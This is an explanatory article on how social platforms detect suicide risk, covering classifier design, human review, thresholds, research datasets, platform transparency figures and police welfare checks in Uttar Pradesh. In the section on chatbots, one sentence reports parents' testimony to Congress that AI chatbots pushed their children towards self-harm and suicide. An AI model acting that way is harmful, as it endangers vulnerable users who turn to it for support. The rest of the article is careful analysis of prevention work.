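# Suicide-risk detection on social platforms: software flags, human review and calls to the police

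## What the pipeline is and who takes part

Large social platforms look for signs that a user may attempt suicide. Software scans posts, comments and live video, other users report worrying content, and trained staff review what is flagged or reported. In the most serious cases, the company asks police or another emergency service to visit the person. Outsiders know most about the system run by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) puts the company's referrals to emergency services at more than 19,000 worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day, but gives no figure for how many of the people referred turned out to be in danger.

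Readers in distress, or worried about someone else, can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK or Ireland, or look up their own country's crisis line.

### From a post to a knock on the door

A post can reach the company's staff by two routes. The older one is a report from another user, such as a friend who reads a frightening status or a stranger watching a live video. A friend may know things that nobody later in the process will learn, such as a recent break-up or a previous attempt. But the friend may not know the person's address, and the platform will not necessarily supply it. Discord, a chat service, tells users that it cannot give contact details or a location to anyone but the account holder.

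The other route, proactive detection, needs no user report. A classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, scores each new post by how closely it resembles one class of content. Email spam filters work the same way. Facebook (2018) described a classifier that compares each post with earlier posts that staff had judged to express suicidal thoughts. It uses the wording, the comments, the time of day and the day of the week. The software flags a post if its score is above a certain level. A flag marks a post for review, whether it comes from the software or from a user who presses "report".

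Both kinds of flag go into the same review queue. According to *Suicide prevention*, Meta's current account of its system, software sorts the queue so that staff reach the urgent cases first.

A person then reviews the post. At Facebook, the reviewers belong to a department called Community Operations, which has included specialists trained in suicide and self-harm, according to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* by Guy Rosen, then a vice president there. The reviewer reads the post and the replies. For a video, the reviewing tool also highlights the moments when comments, reactions and reports from viewers jumped. The reviewer has this evidence about the post but has never met the person who wrote it. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Catherine Card, 2018) quotes Dan Muriello, an engineer on the project, as saying that the team were not doctors and were not trying to diagnose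 anyone.

The reviewer may then decide that nothing is wrong and close the case, or may remove the post. Meta lets people talk about their own suicidal thoughts but bans material that celebrates suicide or shows how to do it. Removing a post has a drawback, because friends can no longer see it and respond. Daniel Reidenberg, who runs the charity Save.org, makes much the same point on Meta's page. If the reviewer thinks the person may be at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend, both of which they can ignore.

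How often each of these happens is mostly unknown. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, lists 356,875 reports under self-harm and suicide for the second half of 2025 and 39,437 enforcement actions, about one for every nine reports. This ratio is a poor guide to how many reports were false alarms, because Snap takes enforcement actions under its rules, and a person in danger may not have broken any of them.

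The remaining option is escalation to the emergency services, though "escalation" can also mean passing a case to a more senior team inside the company. Platforms usually contact the emergency services only when they judge the risk to be imminent, meaning that the person may attempt suicide very soon. TikTok (2024) reserves the right to call local emergency services over a "specific, credible, and imminent threat" to life. *Safety Processes on Social Media*, from the US national crisis line, 988 Lifeline, similarly advises platforms to call 911 if they believe the risk is imminent.

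Companies largely decide for themselves whether to call the police. US and Canadian law allow emergency disclosure, which means giving user data to the authorities without a court order because a life may be in danger, but *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that neither country's law requires it. TSPA, the trade association for people who do this work, likewise says in *Law Enforcement Referral* that each organisation has to decide what to pass on beyond the legal minimum.

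The information responders receive varies widely. In the United States, the call usually goes to a local 911 centre, and Facebook's software helps staff work out where the person is, according to WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. ECRI's *Facebook and Real-Time Screening for Suicide* (2019) recounts one case in which staff could give the exact location of a man's phone. Police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh have to do more of the locating themselves. *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Shefali Srivastava, 2026) describes an alert that contained a link to a video. Officers usually also get a phone number, which they use to trace the SIM registration and then the phone.

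In a welfare check, or wellness check, police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe. The alert that Srivastava describes reached the Uttar Pradesh police at 11.48 pm on 10 November 2025. Local officers traced the 22-year-old who had posted the video within five minutes and found him at home with his parents, who did not know anything was wrong. The officer in charge was the first person in the chain who could see him and ask him questions. He sat down and talked to the young man, without a set procedure for counselling.

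### Two ways to be wrong

Software and people can both make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flag on someone who is not at risk. Card writes that Facebook's early classifier produced many of these because people use the language of suicide to complain about things like homework, and the results were of little use to reviewers until engineers dealt with this. Users also produce false positives. The Ringer (2017) describes a case in which an acquaintance flagged some song lyrics, and police came and stayed for two hours. A false negative is a person at risk whom the system misses, such as someone whose last post is an ordinary holiday photo.

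How much trouble false positives cause depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition sought is among all the cases examined. Take some invented numbers. A platform scans one post each from a million people, and 100 of those people are truly at risk, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The software flags 1,000 people, of whom 80 are at risk. Then:

- recall, the share of people truly at risk whom the system catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%;
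- precision, the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

Both figures describe the same program, so a company could truthfully advertise the first and a critic could truthfully complain about the second.

If 1,000 of the million were at risk instead of 100, and the program erred at the same rates, it would catch 800 of them and still raise about 920 false alarms. Its precision would rise to about 47%, even though the software had not improved. People in a suicidal crisis are rare among everyone who posts on a given day, so even a decent classifier will flag many people who are fine, which is a good reason to have a person review its flags before anyone calls the police.

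Both measures also depend on knowing who was truly at risk, which is harder than it sounds. Facebook trained its classifier on reviewers' decisions, so a high score means that a post resembles the ones that worried reviewers. A police visit does not always settle the matter either. Srivastava reports that a college student in Kanpur Dehat, also in Uttar Pradesh, told police she had posted a video only to gain views. That may have been the whole truth, but someone who really had been in danger might well say the same with officers at the door.

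### From user reports to chatbots

Meta dates its work on suicide prevention from 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook users can report suicidal behavior with new online tool* (2011) reports that Facebook began working in 2006 with the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the US crisis line now called the 988 Lifeline. By 2007 MySpace was the Lifeline's largest source of referrals, according to Anne Collier's *Will the global village have a ‘911’?* (2011). The Child Mind Institute, a US charity, says that Facebook users could not flag suicidal content until the summer of 2011. That December Facebook added a confidential online chat with a crisis worker. A friend reported the post, staff reviewed it, and the person who wrote it received an email with the Lifeline's number and a link to the chat, according to Brooke Donald's *Facebook aims to help prevent suicide* (2011). If the danger seemed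 imminent, Facebook encouraged friends to call the police. A company spokesman told Donald that software to search the site for suicidal posts would be far too difficult, because a computer could misread so many comments.

Three years later, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line, tried something similar on Twitter. It launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Any Twitter user could sign up, and the software then checked the tweets of people they followed against a list of worrying words and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on how to offer support. Samaritans presented the tool as a second chance to see a tweet that a friend might have missed. Radar never sent anyone to a user's home, but people objected to the monitoring itself. Samaritans did not notify the people being monitored or give them a chance to consent.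 Many who used Twitter to talk about their mental health said they would have to censor themselves, and critics pointed out that a bully could sign up as easily as a friend. Civil Society, a news outlet for the charity sector, reported a petition with more than 1,200 signatures and complaints that the app breached the Data Protection Act. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November and apologised a week later. It closed the tool permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

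Facebook began using software to detect suicide risk in 2017, a year when several people broadcast their deaths on its live video service. In March, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced a limited US test of software that would look for concerning posts nobody had reported. Late that year Facebook began to extend detection to other countries, but not to the European Union. Uttar Pradesh joined Meta's programme in 2022. Detection has most recently extended to AI chatbots. In September 2025 the US senator Josh Hawley cited parents' testimony to Congress that chatbots had pushed their children towards self-harm and suicide (*Hawley Letter to Snap*, 2025). By July 2026 Meta was alerting some parents when a teenager's chat with its AI assistant suggested a risk, and it was building a way to contact emergency services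 about such chats.

### Four views of the practice

It is still unclear whether any of this reduces suicides, and *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of the research, called for large, well-designed studies to find out. Views on the practice fall roughly into four camps. Meta argues that a company able to spot a crisis should look for it and send help, because friends report many posts too late or never. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar interviewed by WHYY, wants the kind of evidence expected of a medical screening test, including accuracy rates and a check for unintended harm. Privacy critics would require consent for scanning and object to a system that users cannot opt out of, as Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* did in 2017. Others would keep the police out and tell someone closer to the person, such as a parent or a trusted contact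 whom the user has named in advance to be told of signs of serious risk.

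## How software finds and ranks posts

Facebook published the fullest public description of such software in February 2018. In September 2021 the company added a note saying that the information might be outdated and referring readers to its Safety Center, where Meta says little more than that the technology uses signals "such as phrases and comments of concern". Engineers may since have replaced every part of the 2018 design. The description is still useful because anyone who builds such a system runs into the same problems, and no other large platform seems to have explained its own system in this much detail.

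### Keywords, examples and weights

Facebook started with a list of words and phrases that experts associated with suicide, much like the list behind Samaritans Radar. Complaints about homework, such as "Ugh, I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself", caused problems for both the list and the early classifier. A list that includes "kill myself" flags this student along with people in real danger, but leaving the phrase out means missing people in danger who use it.

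Facebook's engineers turned to a classifier, which can combine many weak signals instead of relying on one phrase. A classifier needs both positive and negative examples. The positives were posts that friends and family had reported and that reviewers had judged to be suicidal. These were relatively few, while every other text post on Facebook could serve as a negative. Card writes that this imbalance made the problem of context even harder. Most of the other posts look nothing like a suicidal one, so training on them helps the software distinguish despair from birthday wishes but does little to help it recognize an exaggerated complaint about homework.

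The solution was to use a much smaller set of negatives, made up of posts that someone had reported as possibly suicidal but that reviewers had cleared. Many of these were exaggerated complaints, so the software could separate them from the positives only by learning how such complaints differ from genuine cries for help.

The first algorithm cut each text into chunks of varying length, called n-grams. Chunks that appeared much more often in the positive examples got positive weights, and those that appeared much more often in the negative examples got negative weights. To score a new post, the software combines the weights of the chunks in it. In an invented example, "kill myself" has a weight of +1.5, "so much homework" has −1.2 and "ugh" has −0.4. The student's post, which contains all three, scores −0.1, while a post with only the first of these chunks scores +1.5.

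Facebook built one classifier of this kind for the text of posts and another for the comments underneath. It fed both scores into a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the comment score is above 0.6 and then whether the post went up before 5 am. The forest also used the type of post, such as whether someone had written on their own timeline or a friend's, and the time and day of posting. Experts had told the company that the early hours of the morning and Sundays are common times for thinking about suicide.

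N-gram models give no weight to a phrase that never appeared in the training posts, even if it means the same as one that did. Facebook therefore added neural networks built on DeepText, its text-processing system, which turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. The company kept the n-gram models too, because the two kinds together worked better than either alone.

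### Why one comment can matter more than the average

Two of the new neural networks did the same jobs as the old text classifiers, one for posts and one for comments. Facebook trained a third, with a narrower purpose, on individual comments from cases that staff had escalated to a second review for possible in-person help. Worried friends wrote things like "Call anytime" under less urgent posts, but under the escalated ones they wrote things like "Tell me where you are" and seemed to think the person needed help immediately.

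The random forest takes a fixed number of inputs, but a post can have any number of comments, so the software has to summarise the comment scores. The following example uses two invented posts with four comments each.

| | Comment scores | Maximum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.35, 0.35, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

On post A, three friends have made small talk and one has asked where the writer is. On post B, four friends have made mildly sympathetic remarks. The comments on both posts have the same mean urgency score, and post B has the higher median. Only the maximum score ranks post A higher, because of its one urgent comment.

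The maximum can mislead on popular posts, because one comment out of 200 is likely to score high by accident. Facebook therefore used five summaries of the comment scores: the maximum, the mean, the median, and the 75th and 95th percentiles. About 5% of comments score above the 95th percentile. If that percentile is high on a post with 200 comments, about ten comments are alarming, so a single odd joke is unlikely to be the explanation. With all five numbers as inputs, the random forest can treat one urgent comment on a post with few comments differently from one strange comment on a post with many.

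In Facebook's best classifier, text accounted for 80% of the total importance of the inputs, and other inputs, such as the number of reactions, accounted for 20%. These percentages measure how much the classifier relied on each kind of input, not how often it was right. The text included comments as well as the post, so the 80% does not show how much the classifier relied on the writer's own words. Facebook said that reports from friends and family, together with their comments, were its strongest signal. This is a concern for isolated people, whose posts may get no comments.

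### Finding posts and ordering the queue

Meta uses software both to detect posts that no one has reported and to rank the posts, videos and livestreams that users have reported. A score that is too low delays the review of a reported post, but it probably means that no reviewer ever reads an unreported one. When reports arrive faster than staff can read them, reviewers may not reach the lowest-ranked reported posts either. Ranking needs only the order of the scores to be right, while detection needs a threshold score above which the software sends a post to a reviewer.

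Choosing that threshold means balancing how many worrying posts the software finds against how many posts reviewers have to read. In an invented example, 100 worrying posts go up in a day. With a threshold of 0.8, the software flags 200 posts, including 60 of the worrying ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 1,000, including 90. The lower threshold finds 30 more worrying posts, and for each of them reviewers have to read about 27 extra posts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many reviewers the company employs and how much the extra posts delay them in reaching the first 60. Facebook's own account shows the same tension. The company stresses keeping false positives away from reviewers so that they can act quickly, but also says it ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall. It does not give the threshold.

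Live video is harder to assess than a written post because a broadcast may begin with only a title, which gives a text classifier very little to score. Viewers' replies provide more text, and Antigone Davis, then Facebook's head of safety, told WHYY that the software could pick up on the tone of replies such as "Please don't do this". But these replies arrive during the broadcast, when there may be only minutes left to act, and there are none to score if nobody is watching.

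### What the labels record

Facebook's training labels come from reviewers' decisions and do not record who later attempted suicide, which the company would usually have had no way of knowing. A grim joke that a reviewer cleared would count as a negative example even if the person who posted it attempted suicide that night, and a frightening post would count as a positive example even if the person was never in danger. A classifier that matched these labels perfectly would repeat both mistakes.

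A second problem is that Facebook trained the software on posts that someone had reported, even though it is meant to find posts that nobody reports. The classifier will work less well for people without attentive friends if they express despair differently from people who have such friends. Facebook's account gives no results that show whether this happens.

Academic researchers work mostly with public posts, very often from r/SuicideWatch, a forum on Reddit where people talk about suicidal thoughts. Many of them use four labels based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical rating tool:

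- Indicator: the post does not explicitly mention suicide.
- Ideation: it expresses suicidal thoughts without a plan.
- Behavior: it also mentions a plan or self-harm.
- Attempt: it mentions a suicide attempt, recent or past.

A post can receive the top label without indicating imminent risk. *RSD-15K* (2025), a large dataset of this type, labels a post "Attempt" if it mentions a past attempt, even if the writer has no suicidal thoughts now. Someone describing an attempt from ten years ago would therefore get a higher label than someone making a plan for tonight, whereas a platform deciding whether to call the police needs to rank the plan for tonight higher.

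The people who assign the labels also vary. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a lecturer and four undergraduates, all in computer science, labelled 2,499 posts using criteria that psychologists had validated. For *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors labelled 1,200 posts. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) has 37,821 posts sorted into suicidal and non-suicidal, and two human coders checked 756 of them, or about 2%. High agreement means that trained people read a post in the same way, but they could still all be wrong about the person who wrote it.

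Medical records do not fully solve this. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Labels*, examined a dataset built from hospital notes and argued that its labels reflect what clinicians chose to write down. Notes with the same label differed in how certain the clinician was and whether the episode was current. A clinical interview would be better evidence than a post, as *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2024) points out, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. But researchers would then need hospitals to take part and patients to share their usernames.

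Some researchers give people questionnaires and then analyse those same people's posts. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies of models that use psychological variables, including several of this type. Two of the studies that asked people directly about current suicidal thoughts had only 52 participants each. Some models had excellent headline scores, but the reviewers rated 13 of the 18 studies at high risk of bias, five as unclear and none as low. Common faults were small samples and not testing on independent data. The reviewers also warned against assuming that a model that detects suicidal thoughts can predict death by suicide.

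### Language models since 2025

Subject to those limits, recent models match human labels fairly well. The best direct comparison comes from a 2026 competition, run as part of the IEEE BigData conference, that gave every team the same 1,635 posts from 153 users of r/SuicideWatch. Annotators had labelled 611 posts as Indicator, 519 as Ideation, 391 as Behavior and 114 as Attempt.

The main measure was F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. A perfect classifier scores 1. The invented classifier from the previous section, with 80% recall and 8% precision, would score about 0.15, because F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. The competition averaged the F1 scores for the four labels, giving more weight to the common ones.

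Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, adapted two versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language model. Averaging their outputs gave a weighted F1 of 0.84, against 0.76 for MentalRoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. The team tested only on users whose posts were not in the training data, so the models could not score well by recognising a user's style. The two Qwen models disagreed on 158 posts, about a tenth of the total. Each was right on less than half of those posts, while their averaged output was right on 60%.

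A weighted score can hide weak results on the rarest label. The system that Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Risk Prediction* scored 0.81 on the same data but found only 73 of the 114 Attempt posts (64%). Of the 1,024 posts that annotators placed in the three higher categories, it put only 37 in the lowest, Indicator, so most of its errors on posts with suicidal content must have been about the degree of risk. It also put 98 of the 611 Indicator posts in a higher category. The system would be a useful filter for a platform that sends everything above Indicator to a human reviewer, but a poor basis for deciding which cases can wait.

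In a separate task, Feng and colleagues tested both ranking and detection. Their models had to identify which of 24 factors, such as hopelessness or poor social support, appeared in each post. One model was very good at scoring posts with a factor above posts without it, averaging about 0.96 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ordering. When its scores were converted into yes-or-no answers, its average F1 was 0.70. Several factors were rare, with as few as eight examples, which makes it hard to find a sensible threshold.

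Facebook's engineers thought that comments helped, and there is now some independent evidence on this. Li and Zhao (2025), in *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, collected 500 cases from r/SuicideWatch, each with three consecutive posts by one user and the comments on the first two. They asked language models to predict the risk level of the third post from the earlier posts, with and without their comments. Adding the comments had small effects. F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.57 to 0.60 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but fell from 0.53 to 0.47 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, perhaps because the extra text interfered with its predictions more than it helped.

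Human annotators in the same study changed their ratings much more. After reading a user's history, they raised the risk level of the latest post in 171 of the 500 cases and never lowered it. Li and Zhao conclude that judging a post alone underestimates risk. This is plausible, but the labelling rules must explain part of the result. Any mention of a past attempt requires the top label, so reading more of a user's history can easily raise the label but can hardly lower it.

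An older type of model can miss fewer suicidal posts than a newer one. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) sorted 60,889 Reddit and Twitter texts into nine categories, one of them suicidal ideation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, missed 32.5% of the suicidal posts without further training and 9.1% after training on examples. A conventional classifier based on single words and word pairs, similar to Facebook's n-grams, missed 2%.

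The 2% is less impressive than it looks because the labels came mainly from the forum in which a post appeared. As Kallstenius and colleagues caution, a classifier could do well by learning how people on each forum tend to write. The result for GPT-4o-mini is also weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

None of these scores would carry over to Facebook, because more than 60% of the competition posts mention suicide explicitly. Such posts are very rare on a general social network, which lowers precision. Feng and colleagues say that any use outside research would need clinical validation and human oversight.

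### Languages and encrypted messages

Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had more training data in some languages than in others. It responded by giving words and phrases with the same meaning similar numbers across languages, so that a pattern from a language with many examples could apply to one with few. This should work for plain statements but is less likely to work for slang and exaggeration, such as dramatic complaints about homework, because these vary by language. Meta now says that it uses the technology "in many countries", but it does not list them or give results by language.

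Research has the same gap. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a 2026 review of 25 studies, reports strong scores but calls for data from more languages and cultures. One effort to fill the gap is *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, for which three experts labelled posts in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.93). But they used a list of suicidal keywords as a guide and did not record how many suicidal posts contained none of them, so the data cannot show how well a classifier does on posts a keyword list would miss. Good data is also scarce because websites delete harmful material, which is partly why *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a 2026 project on harmful suicide content, ended up with only 452 entries.

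When private messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. A classifier on the company's servers therefore has no readable text to score. The recipient can still alert others.

WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger encrypt messages end to end by default, according to Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026). Instagram offered this encryption only as an option, which Meta withdrew on 8 May 2026. Instagram told 9to5Google that very few people had opted in. Meta can therefore read Instagram messages when it needs to, but it does not necessarily scan them for suicide risk. Its current account of its detection technology mentions posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram but not private messages between users.

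### What platforms disclose about detection

Platforms publish many figures on automated detection, but hardly any show how many people at risk the software finds. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a "proactive rate" for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, which is the share of rule-breaking content that Meta found and acted on before anyone reported it. Meta's rules allow people to talk about their own suicidal thoughts, so the rate excludes many of the posts that matter most for prevention.

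Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that in one quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. This rate covers every kind of rule, and it is a share of everything users posted, though a share of everything Meta removed would be the more natural measure. Meta also says it is starting to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, but does not say whether these have changed how it looks for suicide risk.

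TikTok's totals have the same drawback because they cover all violations together. Khusoko, a Kenyan business news site, reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, including 178 million detected by automation, and later restored 8.8 million.

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) is more useful because it separates self-harm and suicide from other topics. Snap took 54,023 enforcement actions in this category in the second half of 2025, of which 14,586 (27%) followed automated detection. For drugs the share was 77%. The gap may exist because software recognises drug dealing more easily than despair, or because users report friends in despair but not the dealers they buy from. The typical time from detection to action was nine minutes for cases that software found and one minute for cases that users reported. Snap also says that it shared suicide resources 38,503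 times, but it does not say how many of those users it had identified through software.

In 2026 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, criticised the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube file in the European Union for presenting safety features as protection without showing that they work. Court records suggest that both companies collect data that could help test these features.

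When Facebook declined to release the accuracy rate of its suicide detection in 2018, Davis said that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to keep the phrases and thresholds secret, but a much less convincing reason to withhold precision or recall, since neither number would help anyone trigger or avoid a flag.

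## How staff review a case and hand it to the police

Once a post is in the review queue, people make most of the decisions. At Meta, software picks out unreported posts and orders the queue. Staff decide whether the writer seems to be at risk, whether to offer help on screen, and whether to involve the emergency services. Facebook promised in 2018 that its software would never take people out of this process. According to Meta's current account, staff still review each case, whether a person or software flagged it.

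Companies publish only an outline of how their staff review cases and hand them to the police. Some of the missing detail comes from Facebook moderation documents leaked in 2017 and from a former employee of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The companies may have changed these practices since.

### What the reviewer has to decide

Meta's reviewers judge both whether there is an imminent risk of self-harm and whether the post breaks the company's rules. The answers often differ, because someone who writes about their own suicidal thoughts may be in great danger without breaking any rule. A joke that mocks suicide falls under a rule that restricts such content to adults, but it is weak evidence that anyone is in danger.

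Reviewers sometimes need information from outside the post to decide a case. Under Meta's current policy, *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, staff may remove a suicide note once a suicide or an attempt is confirmed, for example by relatives, the police or the press. Until then the note may stay up, which gives friends a chance to see it and respond.

Live video makes the choice harder. In 2017 Facebook let people broadcast self-harm because it did not want to "censor or punish people in distress", according to CBS News' *Facebook rules reportedly allow livestreaming of self-harm*, an account of the leaked documents. Moderators could remove the video "once there's no longer an opportunity to help the person", unless it was newsworthy. Ending a broadcast cuts the person off from viewers who might talk to them or know where they are, and the reviewer can no longer see what is happening.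 But the longer it runs, the more people may see someone die, and moderators had to judge from the video when it was too late to help.

In less urgent cases, the 2018 version of Facebook's system showed the message with helpline numbers the next time the person opened the site. Someone who checks Facebook every hour may see it soon enough, but someone who has put the phone away for the night won't see it in time to help that night. Mistaking an emergency for a less urgent case can therefore do as much harm as closing the case.

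The reviewers who make these judgements are not clinicians. 988 Lifeline advises people who manage online communities to put a person at risk in touch with a crisis service rather than take on the role of a mental health professional.

Reviewers may also have very little time. Reports prompted by the leaked documents said Facebook's moderators often had just ten seconds to decide, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. That is enough time to read a short post, but not to read 40 comments or watch a ten-minute video. The figure is for moderation in general, though, and Facebook's suicide specialists may have had longer. Many moderators also found some of the company's policies inconsistent and peculiar, although the rules on sexual content reportedly confused them most.

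There is a little evidence on how often reviewers agreed with the software. During the US test in 2017, Facebook product manager Vanessa Callison-Burch told BuzzFeed that people whose posts the software had flagged were more likely to be sent support than people whom users had reported, according to The Independent's *Facebook using artificial intelligence to help suicidal users*. She took this to mean that the software was more accurate than user reports. It also suggests that the software was not sending reviewers an unmanageable number of jokes about homework. But software trained on reviewers' decisions would do well on this measure even where reviewers were wrong. Facebook could also have raised the rate by setting a high threshold, so that only the most obvious posts reached reviewers.

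### Passing the case on

At Facebook, the person who first read a post did not usually hand the case to the police. The 2018 account mentions a secondary review for possible in-person help, and Rappler, a Philippine news site, citing the 2017 leak, reported that the company had a law enforcement response team. Meta now says that its Community Operations staff decide whether to "recommend" contacting emergency responders. The word implies that someone else makes the final decision, but Meta does not say who.

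A second reader takes time but catches some mistakes. Suppose each reader wrongly treats one harmless post in ten as an emergency. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misjudge only one harmless post in 100. In practice, both read the same words, so a joke that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The second reader helps most when they have new information, such as comments posted since the first review, or know more than the first reader about what an emergency looks like.

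IBTimes UK's *Facebook leak* reports that after the leak, Facebook's head of global policy management, Monika Bickert, promised to make it easier for reviewers to contact the police. Later that year, Rosen announced that software would help staff find the contact details of the right responders. Finding them is a problem for Facebook because a reviewer may be on a different continent from the person in danger.

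Rosen also wrote that cases went to local authorities twice as quickly when software had marked them as needing immediate attention. Moving these cases up the queue probably accounts for some of the difference. But the software presumably marked the clearest emergencies, which reviewers would have decided faster anyway, so the comparison overstates the effect of moving them up.

### When other platforms call

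Snap has given the firmest public description of when it calls the police. In a letter to a coroner, Snap (2022) wrote that if staff reviewing a user's report believe someone may be in distress, they send that person support resources. It said they escalate to law enforcement in cases of "imminent threat to life". In its latest transparency report, Snap writes more vaguely that safety staff "are equipped" to notify emergency services as needed.

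TikTok has published two different thresholds for calling emergency services. Its 2024 guidelines allowed a call over a specific, credible and imminent threat, such as someone sharing details of a plan to harm themselves. TikTok's *Suicide & self-harm*, a page about its safety work, says that staff may alert emergency services when those services could help a person who "may be at risk". Only this looser wording would let a reviewer call about a frightening post that contains no plan. Both say "may", so neither requires a call.

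Discord investigates reports of suicide or self-harm and may contact the authorities, but it asks users to call the police as well in an emergency. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* asks viewers who think someone is in danger to contact the local emergency services and flag the video. Calling directly matters because a report to the platform joins a queue, and the staff who read it may decide not to contact the authorities.

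Discord encourages people to contact the police even if they know very little about the person at risk, because officers can ask the company for information that it would refuse to give a friend. In the year to March 2026, police forces sent Discord 1,711 emergency requests for user data, and it supplied information in 1,045 cases (61%), according to Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026). Discord contacted the police on its own initiative far less often, 178 times. These figures cover every kind of emergency, including threats to other people. Discord supplied data for 65% of requests from the United States but only 38% of those from Brazil.

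### How many cases reach the police

The same report gives figures for several stages of the process, which few other platforms do.

| Discord, March 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports about self-harm | 459,511 |
| Accounts given a warning, restriction or other action short of a ban | 39,487 |
| Accounts permanently disabled | 576 |
| Appeals against self-harm decisions | 13,920 |
| Appeals granted | 2,975 |
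| Disclosures to police on Discord's own initiative, for any threat to life or of serious injury | 178 |

Discord went to the police at most about once for every 2,600 reports, assuming all 178 disclosures concerned suicide. The rate is lower if any concerned planned violence. The other reports were not necessarily false alarms, since several people may report the same message and people in distress may have received a helpline number instead.

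Appeals are better evidence of the quality of review. Discord granted about 21% of appeals concerning self-harm, the highest rate in any category and about twice the average. The company warns against reading reversals as failures, and people who appeal are not typical of everyone it acts against. Still, the figures suggest that staff or software often misjudge posts about self-harm, perhaps because a plea for support can look much like content that encourages self-harm. Appeals can't correct the cases reviewers miss, because users appeal only when Discord acts against them.

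Snap's figures include the number of times its staff shared suicide resources, but not how often they notified emergency services. Meta publishes the number of referrals it made to emergency services without saying how many posts its staff reviewed in the process.

The available figures also don't show how fast Meta's referrals have grown. Rosen reported more than 100 wellness checks in one month of 2017, and Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018, but both counted only cases that software had found, leaving out those that began with a friend's report. The 2025 total of more than 19,000 comes to about 1,600 a month, and some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of case.

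### From Meta's alert to the door in Uttar Pradesh

When Meta decides to alert police in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, it phones and emails a single social media centre at police headquarters in Lucknow, which is staffed around the clock, according to an official statement reported by the Indian newspaper Greater Kashmir. Meta therefore does not have to work out which of the state's many police stations is nearest.

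The centre then has to find the account holder's address. The head of the centre told Srivastava that officers trace the SIM registration and the phone through a server belonging to the state's Special Task Force. They send the details to the district police and the state's 112 emergency service. The target is for officers to arrive within 15 minutes. According to the official statement, however, local police use a location that Meta provides. Meta may send a location in some cases and only a phone number in others.

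The procedure worked as intended in November 2025, when officers traced the 22-year-old in Firozabad district within five minutes. He had posted his video on Instagram only minutes before the alert reached Lucknow, so Meta's detection and review must have been quick, and his home was two kilometres from the local police station. If Meta's staff had taken an hour to review the video, the five-minute trace would have mattered much less.

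A case in Unnao district four weeks earlier went less smoothly. The alert about a 19-year-old's Instagram video arrived at 8.35 pm on 13 October, and the local officer, Devendra Kumar Awasthi, reached the right village within 16 minutes. But the location was too vague to identify a house, and the phone number was registered in someone else's name. Nobody he asked recognised the young man. Awasthi showed the video to villagers until, with the village head's help, he found the family's home and arrived in time.

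Neither the classifier nor Meta's reviewers caused these two problems, and a more accurate flag would not have solved them. Families share phones and SIM cards, and phone masts give a less precise location in the countryside, where they are far apart. The search also revealed the young man's crisis to his village. Police in Kanpur Dehat made a similarly public search for the student who told them she had posted for views. Her phone was off, so officers went door to door with her photo.

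Failures of this kind are common. The centre received nearly 740 alerts between January 2023 and mid-June 2024, or about ten a week, and the police counted 457 of them as lives saved. According to the official statement, local police could not reach the person in the other 280 or so cases (38%) because locations were unclear or crowded, phones were switched off, or the cases came from other states.

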